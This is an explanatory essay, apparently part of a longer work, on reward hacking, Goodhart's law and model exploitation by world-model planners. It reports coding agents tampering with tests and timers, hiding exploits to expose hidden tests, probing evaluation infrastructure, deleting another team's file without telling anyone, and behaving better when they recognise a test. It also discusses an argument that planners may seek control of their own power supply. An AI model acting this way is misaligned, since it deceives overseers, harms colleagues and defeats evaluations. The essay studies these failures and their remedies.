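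When the training objective itself is wrong, however, Hägele and colleagues expect a more capable model to follow that objective more accurately and consistently. Most of the remaining error would then be the gap between what its developers rewarded and what they wanted.

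## Reward hacking in evolved programs, game players and language models

A company that wants working software may reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests, but passing them is only a proxy for working well. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend, such as editing the tests. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in government policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers any proxy that stops tracking the real goal once someone optimizes it hard.

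### The mathematics of Goodhart's law

Suppose each candidate solution has a true value V, and the proxy measures it with an error X, so the proxy score is U = V + X. Let V and X be independent, each following a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best proxy score among 1,000 candidates averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score, and the winner's expected true value is about 2.3. In general,

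average of V when U = u: u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the value and the error.

Choosing from a million candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected proxy score to about 6.9 and the expected true value to about 3.4. The proxy overstates the winner's true value by more as the number of candidates grows, but the true value still rises. A developer would therefore gain from searching harder, even though the result would fall short of its proxy score.

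That gain can vanish if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Half the time, the best proxy score among 1,000 candidates will exceed about 460, but the top scorer's expected true value is only about 0.006. With 100 candidates it would be about 0.06, so choosing from more candidates gives a worse result, hardly better than picking at random. This happens because a single enormous error is far more likely than an unusually good candidate, whereas with normal errors a high scorer is most likely to be both fairly good and fairly lucky.

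Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied what this means for language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to answer x. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small divergence, while its answers are no better than the original model's.

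Suppose, for example, that the original model gives one answer in a trillion that the proxy overrates by a million points. Training the model to give such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average proxy score by about 1,000 points, at a divergence of only about 0.02. Always choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of 5.9. If the proxy's error were normally distributed, a one-in-a-trillion error would be only about 7 points, and the same training would raise the average score by 0.007 points.

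Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. The theorem may therefore not apply to those models, though it could apply to other rewards that developers might use. It seems more relevant to coding environments, where the error has no natural limit if an agent can overwrite its own score.

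David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. The example with normal errors illustrates the regressional variant, in which selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. In the extremal variant, the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones. A shorter running time usually means a more efficient program, but a running time of almost zero probably means that the timer is broken. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful programmers write many tests, but adding empty tests doesn't improve a program. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the proxy, as when a contractor learns which tests the client will run and makes only those pass.

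### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the total true reward it earns on average, and J′(π) the total proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with

J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁).

In other words, switching from π₁ to π₂ improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good.

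A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards for those actions. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is one point for each hour spent on the kitchen or the bedroom, while its proxy reward gives one point for an hour on the kitchen and two for an hour on the bedroom. Three hours on each room earn 6 true points and 9 proxy points. One hour on the kitchen and four and a half on the bedroom earn 5.5 true points and 10 proxy points. Unless the true and proxy rewards rank all policies the same way, some switch like this raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, and an agent that can choose any policy can make it.

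This standard is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if it permits a harmful trade, even one that training never finds. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find one. Skalse and colleagues also showed that imperfect but unhackable proxies exist when an agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, so restricting what a system can do may make a rough proxy safe.

These results require only a range of candidates, a score, and something that favors high scores, much as Fisher's explanation of sex ratios requires only inheritance and selection. They don't depend on a particular architecture, or on neural networks, tokens or human text. The mathematics doesn't determine which errors a given system can find and exploit.

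### Self-copying programs, a racing boat and an image generator

Digital evolution provides examples from systems without neural networks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects stories from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures. One came from Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with mutations.

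Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, his system measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The rate held steady for a while, then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had an even chance of getting through the test and could then copy faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the normal environment.

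The organisms could not have planned this or learned it from human writing. Ofria's system deleted organisms that copied themselves quickly during the test, but fast copiers left more descendants outside it, so selection favored programs that behaved differently when tested.

In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a neural network they had trained with reinforcement learning to play *CoastRunners*, a boat racing game. A human player understands that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

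Diffusion models, which have a different design again, generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues treated each step as an action and the finished picture's score as the reward. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the score came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The image generator learned to draw lettering that loosely resembled the name of the number, and LLaVA accepted the pictures even though they showed the wrong number of animals.

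### Language models and a learned reward

People can't rate every answer a language model might give, so developers collect some human ratings and train a reward model to predict them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a language model optimizes too hard for a reward model's score.

Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and could compare the proxy score with the gold score at each stage.

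They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. α determines how much gold reward the optimization gains at first, and β determines how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

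The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can translate the curve into numbers of answers. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward would peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and return to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

In the regressional variant with normal errors, the true value kept rising, so the fall after the peak is worse than that variant predicts. Larger proxy models and more training labels raised the peak. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold reward peaked at about the same divergence as a smaller model's. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without improving the gold reward, so it had about the same effect as stopping early.

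Best-of-n sampling comes close to a matched control. The network's weights stay fixed, so choosing from more answers can't change how it generates them or how closely it imitates people. Only the amount of selection varies, and the failure appears as selection increases. However, the gold reward is itself a model's judgment and has its own faults. The curves therefore measure how far one reward model departs from another, which may differ from how far it departs from what people want.

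### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents can tamper with their proxies more easily, because they often work on the same computer as the scoring program. In its safety report on o3, OpenAI (2025) summarized tests by METR that had found reward hacking in roughly 1 percent of task attempts, though the rate varied greatly between tasks. When METR asked o3 to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time.

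METR's June 2025 report gave a reward hacking rate of 0.7 percent on its general software tasks and 30.4 percent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that the rates might differ because agents could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. If so, the same network with the same training cheated about 43 times as often because it could see how it was scored.

By 2026, cheating could determine the result of an evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the Hugging Face attack, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the affected attempts,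 the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. AISI gave models hacking tasks in which they had to find a hidden string. It counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal and was outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model reviewed the reasoning and actions in each run, and AISI checked this monitor against cases of cheating that people had found. The monitor can miss cases, so the reported rates are minimum estimates. Every model cheated at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted them to.

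AISI accidentally misconfigured one evaluation so that it was impossible to solve. The model taking it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating. He had 22 models each attempt 23 hacking tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating. Models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, greatly reduced cheating. However, four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching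 the web toward probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

The figures below come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't rank the studies or show a trend over time.

| Source | What was tested | Rate of cheating or reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarizing METR | o3 on METR's tasks, 2025 | About 1% of attempts |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) | Models on tasks that require tools | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
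| AISI, with rates from The Decoder | Five models on hacking tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| Kouremetis | 22 models on hacking tasks | 33.0% with the ordinary prompt, 8.5% with the strictest |
| Gray Swan, with the range from Faisal | 20 models in 25 scenarios, December 2026 | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

A comparison of AI agents by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, covers workplace tasks as well as tampering with scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in the comparison, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest. The newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

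A low rate of cheating may partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. Adding a sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced this to 7 percent. The same sentence reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, Ofria's organisms show that selection under test can make behavior differ between tests and other settings without any understanding of what a test is.

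### Cheating when there is no answer to find

In the studies above, a model could often gain something by cheating. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed that opportunity. The tasks came from three large software projects, and each asked for a fix that the project's programmers had since made. A badly prepared copy of a project may still contain the fix in its records of later changes. Gui deleted those records, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so the models could inspect the code and propose a solution but had no existing fix to copy.

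Eight models attempted 20 tasks three times each, and nearly all of them searched for the answer. They typically began honestly, then looked through the project's history when they got stuck. Some then searched the raw storage beneath that history and the rest of the computer. No model searched for the answer on two tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file type label, which were among the easiest. Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline. Its only flagged behavior was listing installed software, which Gui considered ordinary work for that task.

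Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer did leak. That would make it a habit left over from past rewards, but the evidence does not yet establish this, because Gui did not observe or alter the models' training and only a search would reveal that the records are gone. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark, tried one possible source after another, and settled on its own plan when they all failed. This behavior fits a search for a payoff at least as well as it fits a fixed habit.

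One could distinguish between the two explanations by convincing the models, truthfully, that no copy of the answer exists and seeing whether they still search for one. A more expensive option is to train one copy of a model in environments that leak answers and another in environments that don't, then test both in Gui's setup.

### How far the incentive explains the record

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, connects the recent conduct of AI agents to the older record of unexpected shortcuts. This comparison is stronger evidence for an incentive-level explanation than the spread of adversarial prompts among language models, because the older systems had little in common. Ofria's organisms had no neural network. The boat's network learned from a game score, not from human writing. The image generator learned from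 captioned pictures but didn't produce its output one token at a time. A single mechanism could explain all these cases only if they shared it, and the obvious candidates are a flawed measure of success and a process that favored whatever scored well on it.

The collected cases are weak evidence of how often reward hacking occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, which left out programs that optimized a reasonable score and did what their designers wanted. Thirty striking cases could come from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand. But one well-documented case in a system without a language model is enough to refute the claim that reward hacking requires a language model, however the cases were selected.

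Reward hacking also grows with optimization pressure, which favors the incentive-level explanation, particularly in the best-of-n experiment, where the network stayed the same. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. That doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, since capability is a poor measure of pressure on a particular proxy. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it can also solve more tasks honestly, and its developers may have trained it differently. AISI concludes that training details, including alignment training, substantially shape the behavior.

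AI systems tend to cheat more on harder tasks, as an incentive-level explanation would predict, because cheating gains them more when an honest solution is difficult or impossible. Gui's tasks, AISI's misconfigured evaluation and the unsolvable tasks behind the Hugging Face attack all fit this pattern. There are exceptions, however. Scientific American describes AISI tests in which some agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

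The older cases show what a selection process favors, but not whether a coding agent pursues its score while it works. Asking the agent doesn't settle that question, because AISI's models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often cheated without mentioning it in their working notes.

Mechanism matters more for the form of the hack. Drawing a number's name instead of the right number of animals worked only because LLaVA could read. Searching a project's history requires some knowledge of how programmers store it, which a language model can learn from human text. Newport's emphasis on imitation may therefore help explain how agents know what to try. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that the style of exploit also varied among language models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change a task's constraints, while the few exploits by GPT-4o mostly involved leaked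 information and weaknesses in how the grader read its answers.

Cheating rates vary too much among language-model agents for architecture to predict them. In Gray Swan's comparison, one such agent had a rate of 0.8 percent and another 62.8 percent. Rates also don't carry over well between tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). On the unfinished benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent.

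Developers can evidently reduce the failure without abandoning language models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Its alignment improvements ranged from the mix of pretraining text to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell which changes helped, or whether the misbehavior came from imitating text or from the reward.

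A more direct comparison would give different architectures the same task with the same flaw. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind designed suitable tasks for reinforcement learning, set in small grid worlds. In one, an agent earns reward for tomatoes that appear watered, and it can make them all appear watered by stepping onto a bucket that changes what it sees. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted this family of tasks into text for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. An objective-driven planner could attempt the same tasks with a cost function based on the visible reward. Its search would rank standing on the bucket above watering the tomatoes unless the cost function or a guardrail ruled that out, and a learned world model would introduce further errors that the search could exploit.

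## Planners that exploit errors in their own world models

LeCun's objective-driven architecture doesn't choose actions by continuing text, so it should lack any failure that comes purely from text continuation. LeCun also argues that it would be safe by construction. That argument holds only if plans that meet the objectives in the world model also meet them in the real world, and recent experiments have measured how often they don't.

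### LeCun's 2022 design

LeCun set out the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An outline published a few months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), divides it into six modules. If someone asks a household robot for a glass of water, a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. The perception module estimates the current state from camera images, including where the glass and the people are. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module rates those states with a single number, which LeCun calls discomfort. A short-term memory keeps track of the states and their costs.

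The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. It covers immediate harms, such as damage to the robot or a broken rule of behavior. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. The robot needs it because the robot can simulate only a short stretch of the future, and a glass left at the edge of a table may not fall until after that.

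The actor adjusts its proposed movements to bring the predicted cost as low as it can, and searches again after the robot makes the first one. With the intrinsic cost and the critic included, the planner chooses actions a₁ to a_T to

minimize Σ_t [C(ŝ_t) + I(ŝ_t)] + V(ŝ_T)

subject to ŝ_t = f(ŝ_{t−1}, a_t) and g(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 for every t.

C, f and g are the task cost, world model and guardrails, as before. I is the intrinsic cost, and V is the critic's estimate for the time after the plan ends. Every state has a hat because it is an estimate. The first, ŝ₀, comes from perception, and the rest come from the world model.

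The formula treats guardrails as constraints, but LeCun has also described them as costs. *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), defines guardrails as fixed terms in the objective, which the search minimizes together with the task cost. Other terms in the sum can then outweigh a guardrail. If a shortcut past a sleeping child lowers the task cost by 10 and raises the guardrail cost by only 8, the robot will take the shortcut. A guardrail is binding only if it is a constraint or its penalty is too large for anything to outweigh, so the constrained version is the strongest form of LeCun's argument.

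### The argument for safety by construction

LeCun argued in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that if engineers hard-wire a system's objectives and guardrails, it cannot misbehave while carrying out a task, because it can output only what satisfies them. In his lecture, he promises safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". A language model offers no such assurance, because its good conduct depends on dispositions that training has spread through its network, and an unusual prompt may get around them.

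The argument has a gap because the search guarantees g(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 only for predicted states, while safety requires g(s_t) ≤ 0 for the states that actually occur. Engineers can sometimes close this gap by adding a margin to the constraint. Suppose the robot must stay at least 50 centimeters from people, and its distance predictions are never off by more than 20 centimeters. If engineers require 70 centimeters in the plan, the robot will actually stay at least 50 centimeters away. More generally, if g changes by at most K for each unit of prediction error, and that error never exceeds D, then requiring g(ŝ_t) ≤ −K·D guarantees g(s_t) ≤ 0.

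The proof is sound, but D must cover every plan the search might choose, including plans unlike anything in the training data. A low average error on test data doesn't provide such a bound. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, and mention the need to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that any behavior that satisfies the objectives and guardrails is good. A robot with a perfect world model could still do harm if its objectives and guardrails left out something people care about.

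### Byrnes's critique and the comparison with laws

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputed that premise in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's position paper suggests that the intrinsic cost might include pain, curiosity, and hunger in the form of a low battery. Byrnes argues that each would give a capable planner a reason to seek control. If running low on power raises a robot's intrinsic cost, and the robot predicts that people may decline to recharge it, plans that secure its own power supply will score well. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals favor the same intermediate ones. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not solve the problem, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell has similar effects, and the system may need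 curiosity to learn.

The position paper also suggests drives that should make the system kind, such as a lower cost when people nearby are joyful. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers would build these drives. The engineers might pay people to rate each frame of video from the robot's camera from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone is happy, in pain or praising the robot. They would then train a network on these ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. Even if its world model predicted the results without error, a planner could earn almost perfect ratings by strapping people to beds and giving them drugs that made them thank it.

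The rating network and the critic would also have to judge situations unlike those they had learned from. Since the planner looks for situations that they rate favorably, it will tend to find ones they overrate. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films of happy people and discovers textures that push the rating network's score abnormally high. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes adds that if the cost module reads the world model's internal variables, and the world model keeps learning, those variables may change while the cost function stays fixed. The function would then no longer measure what its designers intended.

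Byrnes admits to guessing at the implementation, since the position paper gives only brief hints. The argument about power-seeking also depends on a planner that can foresee people's decisions and act to change them, which is far beyond current latent world models. The argument that the planner will find mistakes in learned networks has better support, because much simpler planners already do this. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture that might address the problems Byrnes identified.

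LeCun told TIME, though not in reply to Byrnes, that designing guardrails is less difficult than people have made it out to be because it resembles designing laws for people. In the lecture slides, he adds that lawmaking already sets objectives for "superhuman entities", presumably meaning organizations such as companies. Laws do restrain companies that can do far more than any individual, but courts interpret words like "reasonable" after the event, and legislatures close loopholes after somebody has used them. Tax lawyers find arrangements that satisfy the letter of the law and defeat its purpose. A planner would do something similar, trying out thousands of plans before each action.

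The guardrails that are easiest to hard-wire are also the narrowest. Engineers can set a numerical limit on how hard a robot's arm pushes, because a sensor can measure the force. But a rule against frightening a child requires something that recognizes fear, and today that would be a trained network with errors of its own.

LeCun also compares AI safety with aviation, where decades of careful engineering made jets reliable, and expects to solve alignment through trial and error in sandboxes. This is a sensible way to develop a machine, but by relying on it, LeCun concedes that the design doesn't guarantee safety. TIME's editors added a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

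### Why search finds a model's mistakes

Model exploitation occurs when a planner does well in its world model by using the model's errors. It can happen even if those errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose a planner has one familiar plan with a true cost of 10, which its world model predicts correctly. It can also choose from unfamiliar plans, each with a true cost of 30. The model's errors in predicting the costs of these plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. An unfamiliar plan looks better than the familiar one if the model underestimates its cost by more than 20, which happens with a probability of about 0.6 percent.

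| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance of choosing one | Average true cost of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 46% | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | about 30 |

The world model is the same in every row. A longer search makes the result worse because it has more chances to find a plan whose cost the model greatly underestimates. This is Goodhart's law with the predicted cost as the proxy, but the error here is in the prediction and can occur even if the designers specified the cost perfectly. This failure also differs from the compounding errors of long predictions, which occur even without a search. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which favors underestimates, so the errors in the chosen plan are larger than average.

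Guardrails have the same weakness. Suppose every shortcut through a forbidden area scores better than any permitted plan, and the world model wrongly places one in 1,000 of these shortcuts outside the area. If the errors are independent, a planner has about a 1 percent chance of choosing a forbidden shortcut when it evaluates 10 of them, and more than a 99 percent chance when it evaluates 5,000.

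David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an early case in 2018. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. When the model's predictions had little randomness, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Making the predictions more random made the model's errors harder to exploit. At the best level of randomness, the agent survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

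### Tests on latent world models

The existing systems closest to LeCun's proposal are latent world models, which predict abstract representations, as he recommends. One example is DINO-WM, which LeCun helped develop. Its planner is given an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to the image's.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether a longer search helps. They used the cross-entropy method, a standard search that starts with 300 random action sequences. Each round, it fits a distribution to the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next 300 from it. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the distribution as its plan. After every round, they ran the current plan in a simulator, always from the same starting point, and compared its predicted cost with the cost it achieved.

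In one task, an agent had to go through a door in a wall between two rooms. The search's plans solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the current plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On all 61 problems where Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier successful plan with the later failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so the error was in the world model's predictions and not in the search.

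The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned both, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would produce, and the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82 percent. The model's error on ordinary validation data had looked normal, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

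Both mechanism-level and incentive-level explanations apply to this failure. The mislabeled positions produced the error, and the planner's objective led the search toward plans that depended on it. Correcting the labels removed most of the failure, but the search itself did not change and would still favor any other error that made a plan look better.

Mislabeled data can't explain every case. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, which included three world models and two search methods, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that a plan found earlier in the search had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 percent. When a robot arm had to move a cube, the final plan failed on 16 percent of the problems solved earlier in the search, although only 3 percent of the actions were outside the range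 of the training data. This suggests that the model can mispredict a sequence even when the individual movements are familiar.

Scores based on the world model's own predictions, including the predicted cost, were only barely to modestly better than chance at separating failing plans from successful ones. This is to be expected, since the search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes appeared to reach the goal.

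*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) had found a larger gap for planners that use gradients. Such a planner calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions to lower it, rather than trying random sequences. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily while the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap, and Agrawal and colleagues suggested that it was more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues confirmed this for the same maze, where the cross-entropy method lost none of the problems it had solved, but found that it wasn't robust on every task.

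### Ensembles, pessimism and other remedies

The oldest common remedy is to train several world models and check where they disagree. Models that start from different random weights tend to make similar predictions where training data is plentiful and different predictions elsewhere. In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues planned with such an ensemble, averaging each plan's predicted results across the models to reduce the effect of any one model's error. On a simulated running robot, their planner matched the performance of a leading method that had no world model, and it needed only about an eighth as much experience.

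Pessimism goes further and treats uncertainty as a cost. Researchers developed it for offline learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a version in 2020 that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward. For a planner that minimizes cost, this becomes

penalized cost = predicted cost + λ · u,

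where u estimates how far the prediction could be wrong and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rahul Kidambi and colleagues took a stricter approach in the same year. If a plan led to a situation their models did not know well enough, they ended the simulation there with a very low reward.

In the numerical example, setting λ = 2 and u = 8 for unfamiliar plans adds 16 to the predicted cost of each. With 1,000 unfamiliar plans, the chance of choosing one drops from 99.8 percent to about 0.3 percent. But the planner would also reject an unfamiliar plan with a correctly predicted cost of 5, because the penalty would raise that cost to 21. Byrnes similarly objects that penalizing an AI for leaving familiar territory could prevent it from learning new things or doing research.

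LeCun also wants systems to estimate how reliable their predictions are, but so that they can explore. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says a system that is unsure what an action will do should take it and correct its model. Infants do this when they throw toys from a highchair to see whether the toys fall. A pessimistic planner uses the same estimate to avoid the action. A system could explore in a simulator and be cautious in the real world, but it would then learn only what the simulator contains.

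Pessimism guarantees that a plan will do no worse than estimated only if u is at least as large as the model's true error. An ensemble can't ensure this, because its members may all make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five models in the two-room task. This helped, but less than correcting the data did, probably because models trained on the same wrong positions tend to agree on the wrong answer.

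Their own remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small additional network. For each pair of consecutive states in a predicted plan, the network infers what action would lead from the first to the second. The planner then adds a penalty if the inferred action differs from the planned one. These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same state. Checking each action separately would therefore penalize good plans too, so the check compares only the sums of the five actions.

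The table gives the percentage of problems that the final plan solved when the planner could not revise it.

| Method | Two rooms | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 39 | 64 |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52 | 61 |
| Stopping the search early | 56 | 68 |
| Penalizing disagreement among five models | 61 | not reported |
| Checking each action separately | 64 | 71 |
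| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 |
| Retraining on corrected positions | 82 | not applicable |

The round-trip check added at most about 3 percent to planning time. It is less useful when the search already works. In a block-pushing task, the check lowered one world model's success rate from 67 to 52 percent, and Tian and colleagues recommend not adding it to such planners.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to improve the world model instead. They first ran the planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the results, an adaptation of DAgger. This gave no improvement on two of three tasks. Adversarial training, which worked better, slightly alters the states and actions in the training data in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict correctly anyway. It raised the gradient planner's success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the task.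 Agrawal and colleagues think a gradient planner needs a model whose predictions change smoothly with the actions. The first method gave the model examples of the planner's own mistakes but did not make its predictions smoother in this way.

Replanning also reduces the harm. In the two-room task, when the planner could observe the result and try again, it succeeded 88 percent of the time without the round-trip check and 89 percent with it. The searches in that test also stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans began to deteriorate. With the cube, the check still raised success from 70 to 81 percent. But a second attempt helps only if the first did nothing irreversible, such as violating a guardrail and injuring someone.

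### What changes when a planner replaces a language model

A planner that outputs motor commands has no tokenizer and writes no text, so it cannot misspell a word or get stuck repeating a phrase. It should also be less likely to adopt goals from human writing. A world model trained on videos of people learns to predict what they do, including when they lie or steal, but the planner would copy them only if doing so improved its score on its objective. For the same reason, a prompt that gets a language model to play a villain would have no obvious counterpart in such a planner.

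Some of these benefits would disappear if the planner had to produce language. LeCun's lecture describes dialog systems that plan in an abstract space and use an autoregressive language model to put the plan into words, much as Cicero did. Such a system could still misstate its plan because of faults in its language model.

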